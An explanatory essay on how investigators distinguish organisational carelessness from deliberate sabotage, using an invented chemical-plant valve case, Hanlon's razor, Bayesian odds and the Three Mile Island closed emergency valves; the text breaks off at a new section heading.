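# Careless Organisations or Capable Adversaries: Explaining Harmful Technology Failures

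## Two explanations for a harmful failure

When a dangerous technology does serious harm, people usually blame either a careless organisation that forgot steps, postponed repairs and left warnings unread, or someone who set out to do damage. The explanation they accept determines whether they respond with better maintenance or more guards, and neither measure does much about the other problem. Safety engineers mostly study carelessness and security specialists mostly study attackers, and their vocabularies do not quite match. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) publishes a joint *Nuclear Safety and Security Glossary* for the nuclear industry, but acknowledges in its introduction that people still use several of the terms differently.

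An invented case shows how hard the choice can be. A chemical plant has a pressure vessel with a safety valve that opens automatically when the pressure gets too high. A hand-operated valve sits on the pipe between them. Fitters close it when they remove the safety valve for testing, and they are supposed to reopen it afterwards. One night the vessel's cooling fails, the pressure rises and the vessel bursts, killing two people. Investigators find the hand valve shut in the wreckage, which means the safety valve could not have relieved the pressure.

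Perhaps a fitter closed the safety valve eight days earlier for a routine test, then left to take a phone call before the last step. His supervisor signed the job off from the office, and nobody checked the handle again. Alternatively, an employee with a grievance, who knew what the valve was for, may have closed it during the night shift. The handle's position fits both explanations equally well. To choose between them, the investigators need other evidence, such as a work order with one step unticked or a second closed valve that no fitter had any reason to touch.

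There are many real cases like that of the forgetful fitter. *Reducing error and influencing behaviour* (1999), a guide from Britain's Health and Safety Executive, describes an experienced tanker driver who broke off to answer a telephone, then drove away with the filling hose still attached. About a tonne of flammable liquid escaped. At the Texaco refinery in Milford Haven in 1994, pumps kept pushing flammable liquid into a vessel whose outlet was closed, while the control system showed the wrong position for a valve. The explosion and fires injured 26 people, none seriously.

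The fitter's story describes an organisational failure, meaning harm that arises from an organisation's ordinary lapses, incentives and blind spots without anyone intending it. The employee's story describes a deliberate act, meaning something a person does to cause damage or to deceive, whether or not they intend its full consequences. The employee may have wanted to ruin a batch and embarrass his boss without ever thinking that people could die, but his act was still deliberate. Treaty law treats sabotage in much the same way. The definition quoted in the IAEA's 2024 guidance covers any "deliberate act directed against a nuclear facility" that could endanger people through radiation, whether or not the saboteur wanted that danger. Including deception means that the term also covers a company that rigs a test, even if nobody there wants anything to break.

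The employee is also an insider, a person with authorised access who uses it to cause harm. The IAEA uses the word for anyone with such access, whether or not they cause harm. A more general word is adversary, an agent who works against a system's safeguards and adapts to them. Forgetfulness does not adapt to safeguards, which accounts for much of the difference between the two explanations.

### Grades of intent

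Between the distracted fitter and the vengeful employee lie several other ways for the valve to end up shut.

| Grade | State of mind | The shut valve |
|---|---|---|
| Honest error | Means to do the job properly | The fitter loses his place after a phone call |
| Negligence | Misses a serious risk that a reasonable person would have noticed | The manager has never asked who checks the valve after a test |
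| Recklessness | Notices the serious risk and goes ahead | The manager knows that valves sometimes stay shut, and starts the vessel without a check |
| Rule-breaking without intent to harm | Breaks a rule on purpose, usually to get the work done | The shift keeps the valve shut because the safety valve leaks and spoils batches |
| Intent to harm | Wants the damage | The employee shuts the valve so that the vessel will burst |

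The wording for negligence and recklessness follows the *Model Penal Code*, a template for legislatures that the American Law Institute wrote in 1962. The Code defines a negligent person as one who should be aware of "a substantial and unjustifiable risk" but is not, and a reckless person as one who is aware of the risk and consciously disregards it. The table leaves out the next grade above recklessness, acting "knowingly", which covers someone who is practically certain of the result but does not want it. This grade matters less in industry than in criminal courts, because few people run a vessel that they are practically certain will burst.

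Rule-breaking fits awkwardly into the ladder because it describes an attitude to a rule, while the other grades describe attitudes to harm. A rule-breaker can also be negligent or reckless, or may have judged correctly that the rule was pointless. HSE calls such acts violations and considers them usually well-meaning and rarely malicious. Its 1999 guide cites a study of Dutch railways in which 95% of the workforce thought that work could not finish on time if everyone followed all the rules.

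The word "deliberate" is ambiguous here. The same guide reports that Soviet investigators of the Chernobyl disaster admitted "deliberate, systematic and numerous violations" by the operators, but operators can break rules on purpose and still want the reactor to stay intact. By the definitions above, such violations count as organisational failure, as do honest error, negligence and recklessness. Deliberate acts are those intended to harm, though deceit can also qualify without any wish to cause damage. A supervisor who signs for a check he knows nobody made, to mislead an inspector, has committed a deliberate act, but one who signs a stack of forms at the end of every shift because everybody does may hardly be deceiving anyone. Real cases will often fall between these, and HSE warns that a single failure can be hard to put in one category.

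The word "accident" does not explain much either. The IAEA's glossary uses it only for unintended events, and uses "incident" for a wider class that includes intended ones. But an unintended event may still have been foreseen. *Preventing slips, overruns, and cancellations*, a 2020 article on what engineering projects can learn from accident investigations, defines accidents as undesired and unplanned "but not necessarily unexpected". By this definition, an explosion caused by a manager's recklessness is an accident even if the manager had been warned about it for years.

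### Stupid organisations, clever staff

"Malice" and "stupidity" are imprecise names for the two explanations, though people often use them, as in Hanlon's razor, the advice not to attribute to malice what stupidity adequately explains. The drafters of the Model Penal Code urged legislatures to give up terms such as "maliciously" because, in the words of Open Casebook's *MPC culpability definitions*, they have "no fixed meaning". "Stupidity" misleads by suggesting that the people involved were unintelligent.

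People who make harmful mistakes are mostly not stupid. The psychologist James Reason, whose work shaped much of modern accident investigation, told an audience of doctors that the best people often make the worst mistakes (Reason, 2000, *Human error*). HSE likewise says that even the most experienced and motivated workers make slips and forget steps, because familiar tasks need so little attention. The arrangement around them deserves to be called stupid. In the invented plant, nobody had noticed that the procedures required a signature to close the valve but not to open it.

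In *A Stupidity-Based Theory of Organizations*, Alvesson and Spicer (2012) called this "functional stupidity", a condition that an organisation itself supports, in which capable people stop questioning its norms, stop asking for reasons and apply their intelligence only to a narrow task. Their examples include financiers before the 2008 crisis who trusted elaborate models and lost sight of the risks their institutions were running. The stupidity is functional because it helps work go smoothly and spares people from having to raise doubts. The paper offers a theory with illustrations, so it cannot show how common the condition is, but it does explain why hiring cleverer fitters might still leave the valve shut.

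An organisation can also be ignorant of something that its members know. One engineer in the plant may know that valves stay shut after tests, while the manager who decides to start the vessel does not. The Model Penal Code counts a corporation as a "person" where relevant, but recklessness requires conscious disregard of a risk, and no one person in this plant both knows of the risk and decides to start the vessel.

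### What started it, and what failed to stop it

The cooling failure was the explosion's initiating event, the first fault or act in the chain that leads to an accident. The shut safety valve was a safeguard, which is any equipment, rule or check meant to stop an initiating event from causing harm. The vessel could have run for years with the valve shut, as long as the cooling worked.

If the employee only shut the valve, he then had to wait for the cooling to fail or make it fail. He also had to be able to turn the handle unnoticed, with no lock on it, no indicator in the control room and no one making rounds. Similarly, according to the IAEA's guidance on sabotage, a successful saboteur at a nuclear site has to defeat both the physical protection (the fences, guards and alarms) and the plant's safety systems and provisions for managing an accident. So one disaster can involve both a deliberate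 start and a careless organisation. A disaster can also start with carelessness and involve deliberate deception later, if a fitter forgets the valve and a supervisor forges the checklist after the explosion.

But a capable adversary can get past safeguards that a careful organisation has kept in good order, so their failure does not prove carelessness. To show that the organisation was also careless, investigators have to identify weaknesses that existed before the attack and that somebody could reasonably have found.

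Reason pictures the layers of defence against an accident as a row of slices of Swiss cheese. Each hole is a weakness, and harm gets through only when holes in many layers briefly line up. Some holes come from "active failures", the unsafe acts of people in direct contact with the system, such as the fitter's lapse. Others come from "latent conditions", which designers and managers create and which can lie dormant for years, such as a procedure with a missing signature. The model suits organisational failure very well but sabotage less well. *The Swiss cheese model of safety incidents* (2005) points out that it directs attention to randomness "as opposed to deliberate action". An adversary looks for holes instead of waiting for them to line up, and may make one where there are none.

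The choice between these explanations matters because, according to *A review of accident models and incident analysis techniques* (2025), the assumptions built into an accident model shape how an investigation is carried out and, through that, what it finds. For example, the IAEA defines the root cause of an initiating event as the failure to detect and correct a hidden weakness, together with the reasons for that failure. An investigator who applies this definition strictly will find an organisational root cause even when a saboteur caused the event. That may be the most useful finding, but it is not evidence of how often sabotage occurs.

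A more radical view is that the two explanations can never be separated. The chemist who writes the newsletter Blackthorn Hedge argues in *Incompetence or Malice?* that nearly every harmful act mixes the two, and that asking which one it was is like asking whether an unknown powder consists of positive or negative ions. The essay reaches this conclusion partly by counting neglect as malice, and a reader objected in a comment that "plain recklessness" would often be a better description. The reader seems right, at least about industrial disasters. The mixtures that matter there mostly involve different people at different points in the chain, and an investigator can examine those one by one.

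### Four questions

If the investigators prove that the employee shut the valve, they have explained at least a large part of what caused this event. That doesn't settle what will fail next, what the plant should defend against, or whom to blame.

The proof may be a poor guide to what will fail next. Reason argued that mishaps fall into recurrent patterns because the same circumstances provoke similar errors regardless of who is on duty. The employee is now in prison, but every other vessel on the site still has an unlocked valve handle and a procedure with a missing signature, so a fitter may well shut the next valve by mistake.

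The choice of defences depends on costs and consequences as well as probabilities. A checklist helps against forgetting but does nothing to stop an employee with a grudge. For that, the plant would need background checks or a rule that nobody works on the vessel alone. An indicator in the control room would reveal the fitter's lapse, and would also reveal the employee's sabotage unless he knew to disconnect it. The owner could think sabotage very unlikely and still pay to prevent it, because a saboteur, unlike a forgetful fitter, can choose the night when an explosion would do the most damage.

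We tend to blame people more for their state of mind than for the damage they cause. Most of us would judge a saboteur who killed no one more harshly than a forgetful fitter whose mistake killed thirty people. Reason cited a finding that some 90% of quality lapses in aircraft maintenance were blameless, though that figure concerns everyday lapses and may not apply to disasters. He also observed that blaming individuals is emotionally satisfying, was legally convenient in Britain, and serves managers by separating a worker's act from the institution's responsibility. Blaming a saboteur can serve managers just as well as blaming a clumsy operator, which is a reason to look carefully at any account of a disaster that comes from the organisation where it happened, whether it blames error or sabotage.

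### The choice of cases

Most of the disasters in the following sections are included because both explanations had serious advocates, or because investigators later revised an explanation they had accepted. The largest group occurred at nuclear sites. Others involved a pesticide factory, a battleship and a carmaker.

Cases like these show how investigators go wrong, but they are not a random sample. They leave out the many ordinary accidents in which nobody suspected sabotage, and the open attacks that nobody mistook for accidents. The proportion of deliberate acts among them therefore cannot serve as a base rate, which is how often a kind of cause occurs among comparable events, before anyone considers the details of a particular case. Estimating a base rate requires a nearly complete list of events, like those that exist for airline crashes.

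Lists compiled by safety bodies have the same limitation. HSE's 1999 guide has a table of nine "illustrative" major accidents, among them Three Mile Island, Bhopal, Challenger and Chernobyl, and attributes none of them to sabotage. But HSE chose the nine to show how human failure at many levels of an organisation contributes to disaster, so the table can't be used to estimate how rare sabotage is. Even a complete list would miss some cases, because sabotage that passes for an accident is recorded as one.

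## Should stupidity be presumed before malice?

People who have to explain a failure without a base rate often fall back on Hanlon's razor: "Never attribute to malice that which is adequately explained by stupidity." According to the blog post *The origins of Hanlon's Razor* (2001), the line appeared in 1980 on page 52 of *Murphy's Law Book Two*, Arthur Bloch's collection of joke laws. The details came from Joseph Bigler, who had written to the same blog a few days earlier about his late friend Robert J. Hanlon of Scranton, Pennsylvania. Bigler said in *Hanlon's Razor* (2001) that the people behind the book had invited the public to submit laws, accepted Hanlon's, and gave him ten copies as a prize.

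The idea behind Hanlon's razor is older than its name. "You have attributed conditions to villainy that simply result from stupidity," says a character in "Logic of Empire", a 1941 story by Robert Heinlein. The Jargon File, a glossary of programmers' slang, quotes the line in its entry *Hanlon's Razor*, and suggests that programmers liked the razor because they worked every day in environments created by well-meaning but short-sighted people. Rowan Simpson's page *Hanlon's Razor* quotes Goethe, who wrote in 1774 that misunderstandings and neglect cause more mischief than malice does. Whether the razor is a good instruction depends partly on whether Goethe's claim about frequency is true.

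Ballantyne and Ditto (2021), in *Hanlon's Razor*, knew of no earlier philosophical or scientific work that examined the principle directly. They restrict it to errors that malice and stupidity could both plausibly explain, which excludes cases such as getting a sum wrong or torturing someone for pleasure. Under their version, one should not blame a moral defect when an epistemic one, meaning a defect in what someone knows or how they reason, would be explanation enough. This is a presumption that good evidence of malice can overturn.

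They read both of Hanlon's terms broadly. Stupidity includes missing information, lapses of attention and even unlucky circumstances, so a person can reason flawlessly and still go wrong. Malice includes self-interest, pride and prejudice as well as the wish to hurt. This distinction is different from the one between organisational failure and a deliberate act. A manager who postpones repairs to protect his bonus shows malice in this broad sense, but he doesn't want an explosion, and if his plant blows up, the cause is still an organisational failure. An investigator could apply the razor carefully, conclude that the manager was greedy rather than confused, and still not know whether anyone had shut a valve on purpose.

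### Greater accuracy

One defence of the razor is that people moralise too readily, so a push in the other direction should make their judgments more accurate. Ballantyne and Ditto collect much psychological evidence for the first claim. Glenn Reeder and colleagues found in 2005 that people ascribe self-interest and other bad motives to their opponents, especially when they are deeply involved in the issue. The philosopher Joshua Knobe and others found that observers see an unintended side effect as more intentional when it is harmful than when it is beneficial. The damage done by a disaster can therefore make people suspect that someone planned it.

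In *The worst-motive fallacy*, Walmsley and O'Madagain (2020) looked for a more specific bias, a tendency to assume that a person's worst motive is their main one. They recruited participants through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, and gave each of them one of four short stories. In one story, a politician plans to hire an unemployed computer engineer, both to help him and to have him send her opponent's supporters to vote on the wrong day. He refuses to mislead the voters. She can now either give him ordinary maintenance work or hire a hacker who will mislead them.

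Participants said which option they expected her to pick. Since she could no longer act on both motives, their answer showed which one they thought was stronger. They then rated each motive from −10 (very bad) to +10 (very good) and said what they would prefer to do themselves. The researchers varied the order of the motives and kept the descriptions equally long. They also controlled for how extreme each motive was (its rating's distance from zero), because people would expect a strong motive to outweigh a weak one.

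The first experiment had 323 participants after exclusions. They tended to expect the character to act on the motive they had rated as worse (p = 0.016, meaning chance alone would produce a link this strong less than 2% of the time). They also expected the characters to behave worse than they themselves would.

The second experiment, which was preregistered, repeated the first with eight new stories added to the original four. The researchers excluded 690 of the 1,657 responses (41%), mostly because people failed attention checks or took the test twice, and they concede that this raises suspicions about data quality. The main effect disappeared among the remaining 967 participants. When the researchers analysed the original and new stories separately, the effect reappeared among the 332 people who read the original stories (p = 0.015) but not among the 635 who read the new ones.

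Walmsley and O'Madagain suggest that the bias could have been cancelled in the new stories because participants found the good motives more extreme than the bad ones (average distances from zero of 7.38 and 5.63). In the original stories, the bad motives were more extreme (8.2 against 7.45). They conclude that the failed replication casts no doubt on their finding. That seems too generous, because they worked out the explanation after seeing the result, and their statistical model already controlled for extremeness. Their other finding, that people expected others to behave worse than they would themselves, is sturdier because it held in both experiments.

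Neither experiment tests the razor. Every story included a bad motive, and participants had no option to say that the politician had made a mistake. There is also no right answer about what a fictional character would do, so the experiments can show that people are pessimistic but not that they are wrong. In another of the original stories, a man is choosing between buying his neighbour a present and robbing a pensioner. It may be quite reasonable to expect the worst of someone who is considering robbery.

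Even if people do suspect malice too often, the razor would correct them only where stupidity really is the more common cause, and Ballantyne and Ditto find no reason to believe this of disputes in general. When two people disagree, each thinks the other is mistaken, but one of them may be right, and that person has made no error to explain. Some people do wrong while thinking clearly, and Ballantyne and Ditto give Pol Pot as an example. Others are both wicked and stupid. Richard Nixon sent burglars to the office of Daniel Ellsberg's psychiatrist to find damaging information about Ellsberg, who had leaked the Pentagon Papers, and it would be odd to insist that only one of those defects explains the burglary.

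The point about disagreement no longer applies once a pressure vessel has burst, because something has clearly gone wrong, but the other points still do. If a rule sets the same presumption for a plant whose staff have been receiving threats and a plant with a backlog of repairs, it will work less well at one of them.

Using the razor well also requires imagining how other people go wrong. Ballantyne and Ditto describe a "method blind spot", in which someone cannot see how another person made a mistake, often because they assume that everyone knows what they know. An engineer who understands what the hand valve in the invented chemical plant was for may not believe that a fitter could forget to reopen it. She applies the razor by considering stupidity first, but decides that it doesn't explain the closed valve and suspects sabotage.

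### Greater charity

The second defence accepts some loss of accuracy because a habit of assuming ignorance might help everyone get along. People who blame a conflict on the other side's bad aims tend to be less civil and less cooperative than people who blame it on ignorance. Ballantyne and Ditto illustrate this with a story that Joe Biden told Yale students in 2015. As a young senator, Biden had complained that Jesse Helms, who was fighting a disability bill, cared nothing for disabled people. The majority leader, Mike Mansfield, replied that Helms and his wife had adopted a disabled boy. He told Biden that he could always question another man's judgment but never his motives, because he did not know them.

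Ballantyne and Ditto are not sure that the razor reliably has this effect. A scientist who prizes her intelligence may resent being called stupid more than being called wicked. People also treat stupidity as a moral failing when they think the facts were easy to check, as many did with people who refused to wear masks during the Covid-19 pandemic. And someone who is reminded to consider another person's motives may become more suspicious.

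Charity is a poor reason for accident investigators to accept a less accurate account. But it has some practical value in a factory, where managers depend on workers to report their own mistakes. A fitter who expects to be accused of sabotage has good reason to keep quiet about a valve he forgot.

The greatest danger of presuming stupidity before malice is that an adversary who expects this presumption can feign incompetence. Ballantyne and Ditto describe this tactic with a cynical maxim: "Never admit to malice when stupidity will suffice." Volkswagen did something similar when it blamed a technical fault for emissions that it had deliberately hidden from regulators.

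Anyone who judges these cases can mistake stupidity for malice, or the reverse. The razor makes the first mistake less common but the second more common. Others support the opposite policy. "How to Swim with Sharks", a darkly comic essay from 1973, advises swimmers to assume that every unidentified fish is a shark, and a security specialist planning a nuclear plant's defences has to think in much the same way. Ballantyne and Ditto reject any fixed policy between Mansfield's and the swimmer's. They would rather people got better at telling stupidity from malice, and they admit that the razor offers no method for doing so.

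### Plots and cock-ups

In politics, people often dismiss an explanation just by calling it a conspiracy theory. Bernard Ingham, Margaret Thatcher's press secretary, told journalists that their work would be more accurate if they "adhered to the cock-up theory" of government. The philosopher Charles Pigden, who quotes him in *Popper Revisited Or What Is Wrong with Conspiracy Theories?*, could find only one real argument for this attitude, Karl Popper's.

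In *The Open Society and Its Enemies*, Popper attacked what he called the conspiracy theory of society, the view that to explain a social phenomenon is to find the people who wanted it and who "planned and conspired to bring it about". He thought this view was left over from the belief that gods arrange events. He accepted that people conspire, but argued that they seldom succeed, because actions have consequences that nobody intends. An article in Big Think retells his example of a house purchase that pushes up the prices of other houses. The buyer did not want this to happen, but someone who assumes that all major events are planned will suspect estate agents of colluding to raise prices.

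Pigden replies that nobody holds the view Popper refuted, that plotters cause everything or always get their way. Even the most paranoid politicians lay counterplots, which would be pointless if plots could not fail. Popper's thesis would be true even in a world full of conspiracies, so it creates no presumption against any particular one. Some conspiracies do succeed. Every coup requires one, and in 1688 several linked conspiracies, involving noblemen, army officers and the king's daughter, removed James II from the English throne. Popper may have been criticising social scientists who look for intentions and then stop looking. If so, his warning still holds, but others were wrong to stretch it into a reason to dismiss every alleged plot.

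Pigden also argues that cock-ups cannot replace conspiracies as explanations, because many cock-ups are failed conspiracies. In 1991, for example, Communist hardliners plotted to overthrow Mikhail Gorbachev, and their failure led to the collapse of the state they were trying to save. The general argument is only half convincing because, although you cannot bungle something without trying to do something, as Pigden says, the aim may be innocent. The fitter, for example, planned to test a safety valve. The argument fits better where sabotage goes further than the saboteur intended.

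Pigden's most useful example is George II, who took a long time after coming to the British throne to announce his chief minister. Meanwhile, rival factions in Parliament competed for his favour by voting him a larger income. Perhaps someone close to him, probably the queen, had planned the delay. Perhaps he was undecided, and she noticed the advantage and told him to keep people waiting. Or perhaps he dithered and was lucky. Lord Hervey, a courtier who watched it happen, remarked that historians often mistake accident for prudence, and declined to choose between the explanations. Pigden treats all three as about equally likely until someone finds a memorandum or a record of an overheard conversation. That may be fair for a royal court, but it would be a bad starting assumption in a chemical plant, where fitters forget valves far more often than employees sabotage them.

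Keeley (1999), in *Of Conspiracy Theories*, looked for a test to separate bad conspiracy theories from good ones, but found that Watergate had all the features he had listed for the bad ones. He identified the main tool of conspiracy theories as "errant data", facts that the official account leaves out or that seem to contradict it. After the Oklahoma City bombing of 1995, for example, doubters asked why the bomber, Timothy McVeigh, would flee in a car without licence plates. Keeley answers that even the best theory should not fit all the data, because some of the data are false and some people behave stupidly. Similarly, if investigators catalogue every valve and logbook in a ruined plant, they will find oddities unrelated to the explosion.

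Keeley thinks it is partly unfair to complain that no evidence could ever refute a conspiracy theory, because plotters, unlike neutrinos, try to avoid detection. He objects to how much a believer ends up having to doubt. At first, a few agents of the federal firearms bureau are supposed to have hidden what they knew about the bombing. When the FBI investigates and reports no such thing, the believer has to suspect the FBI too, and then the newspapers. For Keeley, people must either believe in the plots and distrust nearly every institution they rely on, or reject them and accept an absurd world, in which terrible things happen without anybody being in control.

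Much of this does not apply to a lone insider. Keeley himself notes that one person acting secretly is not a conspiracy. An employee who shuts a valve on the night shift has no accomplices who could expose him, and the inspectors who fail to catch him need not be involved. Scepticism about a vast cover-up is therefore a poor reason to doubt that sabotage occurred.

Mandik (2007), in *Shit Happens*, accepts that the world is absurd. He argues that we can hardly ever establish what a group of plotters was thinking. If a woman leaves a building by the front door, we may say that she wanted to go out and believed it was the only exit, but this assumes much else, such as that she did not think the door would set off a bomb. With several people, each guessing at what the others are thinking, the possible explanations multiply. We could normally ask people what they were thinking, but plotters lie,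 so many stories still fit the facts. Mandik thinks we have no more reason to believe any of these stories than to say that "shit happens".

This argument proves too much. Mandik admits that most of the difficulty arises before secrecy is considered, so the same doubt applies to almost any historical event involving several people. He suggests that we can still believe al-Qaeda planned the attacks of 11 September 2001 because this isn't really a conspiracy theory, since the plotters failed to keep their secret. The argument seems to go wrong earlier, when he moves from stories that fit the facts to stories that are equally plausible. A shut valve could be explained by one missed signature or by a pact among seven employees who have lied consistently ever since, but the missed signature is more likely.

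### The razor in odds

*Conspiracy Theories as Agency Fictions*, a post on the forum LessWrong, lists conditions under which a plot will seem likelier than it is. They include an event that is hard to model, a subject that is tiring to think about, and the fact that something has gone wrong. A reactor accident meets all of them. The post recommends comparing the probability of a plot with the probabilities of other explanations, and there is a standard rule for doing this:

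posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The prior odds are the probability of carelessness divided by the probability of malice, before anyone looks at the evidence. They should come from a base rate if there is one. The likelihood ratio is how many times more probable the evidence is under carelessness than under malice. Multiplying the prior odds by the likelihood ratio gives the posterior odds, which are the odds of carelessness against malice given the evidence.

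Suppose that one burst vessel in a hundred is caused by sabotage and the other 99 by carelessness, so the prior odds of sabotage are 1 to 99. In the wreckage of one vessel, investigators find a second closed valve that no fitter had any reason to touch. They judge this to be 20 times more likely if the vessel was sabotaged than if someone was careless. The posterior odds are then 20 to 99, so the probability of sabotage is 20/119, or about 17%.

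Many people find this surprisingly low, but counting cases can help. Suppose saboteurs caused 100 of 10,000 burst vessels and careless organisations caused the other 9,900. Suppose also that a second closed valve turns up in 40% of the sabotage cases and 2% of the careless ones, a ratio of 20. That gives 40 sabotage cases and 198 careless ones with a second closed valve. The valve is good evidence of sabotage, but carelessness is so much more common that it still accounts for most of the cases where the valve appears.

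The result depends heavily on the starting point.

| Prior odds of sabotage | Probability if the ratio is 1 | If the ratio is 20 | If the ratio is 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 99 | 1% | 17% | 50% |
| 1 to 9 | 10% | 69% | 92% |
| 1 to 1 | 50% | 95% | 99% |

Investigators can multiply the odds again for each further clue, provided the clues are independent. A clue ten times more likely under sabotage than otherwise would raise the probability of sabotage from 17% to about 67%. But if the second closed valve and a witness's suspicions both trace back to the same foreman, counting them separately would overstate the case for sabotage.

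Hanlon's phrase "adequately explained by stupidity" covers only one quantity in this calculation, the probability of the evidence if someone was careless. It leaves out the prior odds and the probability of the same evidence if someone was malicious. An adequate explanation can therefore still be less likely than the alternative. Threats from staff at a plant might, for example, make sabotage as likely as carelessness before the evidence is considered. If the evidence then has a 50% chance of appearing under carelessness and a 90% chance under sabotage, carelessness adequately explains it, but the odds are 9 to 5 in favour of sabotage.

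An explanation can also be inadequate and still be right. In the earlier example, carelessness would produce a second closed valve only one time in fifty, but it was still about five times as likely as sabotage. The example puts numbers on Keeley's advice about errant data. The razor gives sensible results when sabotage is rare and the evidence doesn't strongly favour it, as in most everyday mishaps. Someone who relies on it in other cases is assuming a prior without saying so.

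A 17% chance of sabotage is far too low to convict the employee, but it may easily justify checking the door records. If missing a saboteur would be 20 times as bad as a needless search, searching is worthwhile when the chance of sabotage is above 1 in 21, or about 5%. Investigators can therefore look for someone who shut the valve while still believing that a fitter forgot it.

### When the adversary imitates an accident

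The ratio of 20 depended on a clumsy saboteur. A cleverer one, knowing what fitters tend to forget, would touch only the hand valve, wait until the day after a routine test, and leave one step of the work order unticked. The evidence would then be about as probable under sabotage as under carelessness, so the likelihood ratio would be close to 1 and the odds would stay near 1 to 99, however long investigators studied the wreckage. The designers of Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged centrifuges at Iran's Natanz enrichment plant, aimed for something like this by making the damage resemble ordinary faults.

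Missing evidence makes sabotage more likely only in special cases. Keeley comes close to treating it as a sign of a skilful plot when he allows that it can count in a conspiracy theory's favour. If finding a second closed valve would raise the odds of sabotage, then looking for one and not finding it must lower them. On the figures above, they fall from 1 in 100 to about 1 in 160. If the investigators were sure that any saboteur would imitate carelessness perfectly, the odds would not change. They would rise only if carelessness normally left some trace of its own, such as an unfinished work order, and that trace was missing.

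Saboteurs who successfully imitate accidents also distort the prior. Because some past sabotage was filed as accidents, the true base rate is higher than the investigators' 1 in 100, and they cannot work out from their files how much higher. They need evidence that the saboteur could not stage, such as a door record on a computer he did not know about, or a run of shut valves too long for forgetfulness to explain.

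## Three Mile Island: why the emergency valves were closed

Investigators at Three Mile Island faced almost the same puzzle as those in the invented chemical plant, but had two shut valves to explain and no door record. The nuclear power station is on an island in Pennsylvania's Susquehanna River. On 28 March 1979 its second reactor, which had been in commercial service for three months, lost cooling water and overheated until about half of its core melted. Almost all of the radioactive iodine stayed inside the plant.

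President Carter appointed the President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island, often called the Kemeny Commission, which was chaired by the mathematician John Kemeny. It blamed the accident on "a series of human, institutional, and mechanical failures". But its staff never found out who had closed the two valves, or why, and some people still suspect sabotage.

### The first two hours

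A reactor of this type has two water circuits. The water in the first carries heat from the core to the steam generators, and high pressure keeps it liquid. In the steam generators, this heat boils the water of the second circuit, called feedwater, and the steam drives a turbine. If the feedwater stops flowing, the steam generators can no longer remove the core's heat.

*The Nuclear Accident at Three Mile Island*, from the local campaign group Three Mile Island Alert, reprints the commission's narrative of the accident. It begins at 36 seconds after four in the morning, when a feedwater pump stopped. The turbine shut down two seconds later. Pressure rose in the first circuit and opened a relief valve, and then the reactor shut itself down. A reactor still gives off heat after shutdown, so three emergency pumps started to replace the missing feedwater. None of their water reached the steam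 generators, because a valve on each of the two supply pipes was closed. The steam generators boiled dry in less than two minutes. Two lights in the control room showed that the valves were shut, but a maintenance tag hid one of them, and nobody knows why the operator missed the other. After about eight minutes someone noticed, and an operator opened the valves.

The relief valve, meanwhile, had stuck open, and water poured out of the first circuit for more than two hours. The operators thought the valve had closed because of a light on their panel, which showed only that the control system had signalled the valve to close.

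Emergency cooling pumps started automatically and forced 1,000 gallons of water a minute into the first circuit. The operators saw the water level rising in the pressuriser, a tank that regulates the circuit's pressure, because steam forming elsewhere in the circuit was pushing water up into the tank. They had been trained to fear a circuit completely full of water, with no cushion of steam to absorb changes in pressure, so they cut the flow to less than 100 gallons a minute. Much of the core boiled dry. At about 6:18 a man who had arrived for the next shift suspected a leak and closed a backup valve, but the damage had already begun.

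According to the commission, the core would have survived if the operators had left the emergency cooling alone, even with the relief valve stuck open. It thought the eight minutes without feedwater added to the confusion but had no significant effect on the outcome. A second inquiry, led by the lawyer Mitchell Rogovin for the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), reached much the same view.

*Sabotage may have started Three Mile Island accident* (Atomic Insights, 2014) disagrees. It argues that eight more minutes of feedwater would have slowed the boiling and the leak, so the man who closed the backup valve about half an hour too late might have closed it in time. This is plausible because a reactor gives off heat fastest just after it shuts down, but the post admits that only a simulation could settle the question. Even if the argument is right, the closed emergency valves would be one of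 several contributors to the accident.

### Forgotten, knocked or shut on purpose

The commission's staff wrote a separate report on the valves but could not establish why they were closed. They listed three likely mistakes. Workers had closed both valves for a routine test on 26 March and may never have reopened them. Operators may have closed them by accident from the control room in the first moments of the emergency. Or someone may have closed them by accident from a control point elsewhere in the plant after the test. The staff could neither confirm nor rule out a deliberate closure.

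The forgotten test is the simplest of these explanations. One omission would explain why both valves were closed, and with both pipes blocked, the plant's three emergency pumps made no difference. Engineers call it a common-cause failure when one cause disables several safeguards at once. The President's Commission found that a 1978 revision of the test procedure had violated the plant's technical specifications without anyone realising.

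The workers who did the test swore they remembered reopening the valves. A checklist would have shown whether they did, but the staff routinely threw it away after the test. Their testimony is less reliable than it sounds, because people who have done a job many times can easily remember the usual sequence instead of what they did on a particular day. A reader with 35 years in the industry made this point in a comment on the Atomic Insights post, adding that when a valve is in the wrong position, it is usually because someone sincerely believes they moved it.

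If the workers did forget, several shifts of operators must have overlooked two lights for nearly two days. That would be surprising in a well-run control room, but a shift supervisor told the commission that this one had never had fewer than 52 alarms lit, and the commission found that nobody systematically checked the valves when shifts changed. Foot-long stalactites of boron hung from valves in the neighbouring reactor's building. Four months before the accident, a mechanic had shut down the whole plant by tripping a switch he thought worked a light. The company's only response was to put a guard over the switch.

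An insider would have found this plant easy to sabotage. As many as 750 people had access to the auxiliary building the day before the accident. Three Mile Island Alert's *Sabotage at Three Mile Island?* reports that the plant did not yet have to follow the "two-man rule", which stops anyone from being alone in a vital area. It also quotes a Los Alamos Scientific Laboratory study that found "very little protection against insider sabotage". Some doors that should have been locked or guarded were open. Several months after the accident, a newspaper reporter got a job as a guard at the plant and walked into the control room unchallenged.

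The same slack management makes both explanations more likely. If nobody checks the valves, they can stay closed for two days whether a worker forgot to reopen them or an insider sabotaged them. In the odds calculation from the previous section, the discarded checklist and the hidden light have a likelihood ratio close to 1, so they barely change the odds. The starting odds favour a mistake, because every test gives someone a chance to forget, while sabotage also needs a person who wants to do it. Like the employee in the invented plant, a saboteur would also have had to wait for the normal supply to fail or make it fail. Meanwhile, two lights on the panel would have shown that the valves were closed.

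That is a reason to think sabotage was unlikely, but it was still worth looking for. In 2014 someone, almost certainly an insider, sabotaged a reactor's turbine at Doel in Belgium. At Three Mile Island, the commission's chief counsel did ask the company for the names of employees with long-standing grievances, and received five. In August 1979 the commission asked the FBI whether it could investigate the valves, but the FBI saw insufficient grounds to go further. Three Mile Island Alert complains that the FBI had simply gone back to the NRC, whose officials blamed human error and faulty equipment.

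The complaint has some merit. An NRC review group conceded that the agency's investigators had no training in investigative techniques, and that notes and logs had gone missing in the first days. The NRC had argued that interviewing all 750 people would take a monumental effort, but interviewing five would not have.

### A case built on coincidences

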